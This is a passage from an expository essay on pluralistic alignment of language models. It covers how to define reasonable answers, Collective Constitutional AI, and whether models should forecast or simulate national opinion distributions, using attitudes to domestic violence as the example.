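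The difficulty then is deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. By that definition, approval of wife-beating could qualify in a country where enough survey respondents condone it. They allow extra restrictions, for instance for safety, but someone has to choose any rule that excludes popular views, because it cannot come from a count of opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes one proposal, Collective Constitutional AI, which lets the public deliberate on the principles a model should follow. After discussing a principle, people may endorse something quite different from what they told an interviewer.

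Little research has tested Overton answers against the views of particular countries. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026 and found ten that evaluated distributional pluralism by country or region, but none that evaluated Overton pluralism that way.

For a forecast, the national distribution is the right target, however unpleasant the opinion. A charity planning a campaign against domestic violence needs to know how many people condone it and where they live. A forecast that nobody does would hide the problem the charity wants to solve. Reporting that 20 per cent of people hold a view doesn't endorse it, so an assistant can forecast opinion accurately and still condemn violence when asked for its own answer. But it may be hard to train a model to do both. When Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a value, the models became worse at identifying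 the other side's answer.

A simulation should match the distribution too, but it has to pass the other tests as well. To try out its messages, the charity would need simulated people who, like the real people who condone violence, do so for the same reasons, hold the same other beliefs, and react about as much to an argument. Developers may have good reason to stop a model from playing such people, since the same simulation could help someone design manipulative messages. If they do, the simulated country will look unanimous because of a safety rule rather than its people's opinions, and a researcher would learn more from asking for a forecast or running a survey.
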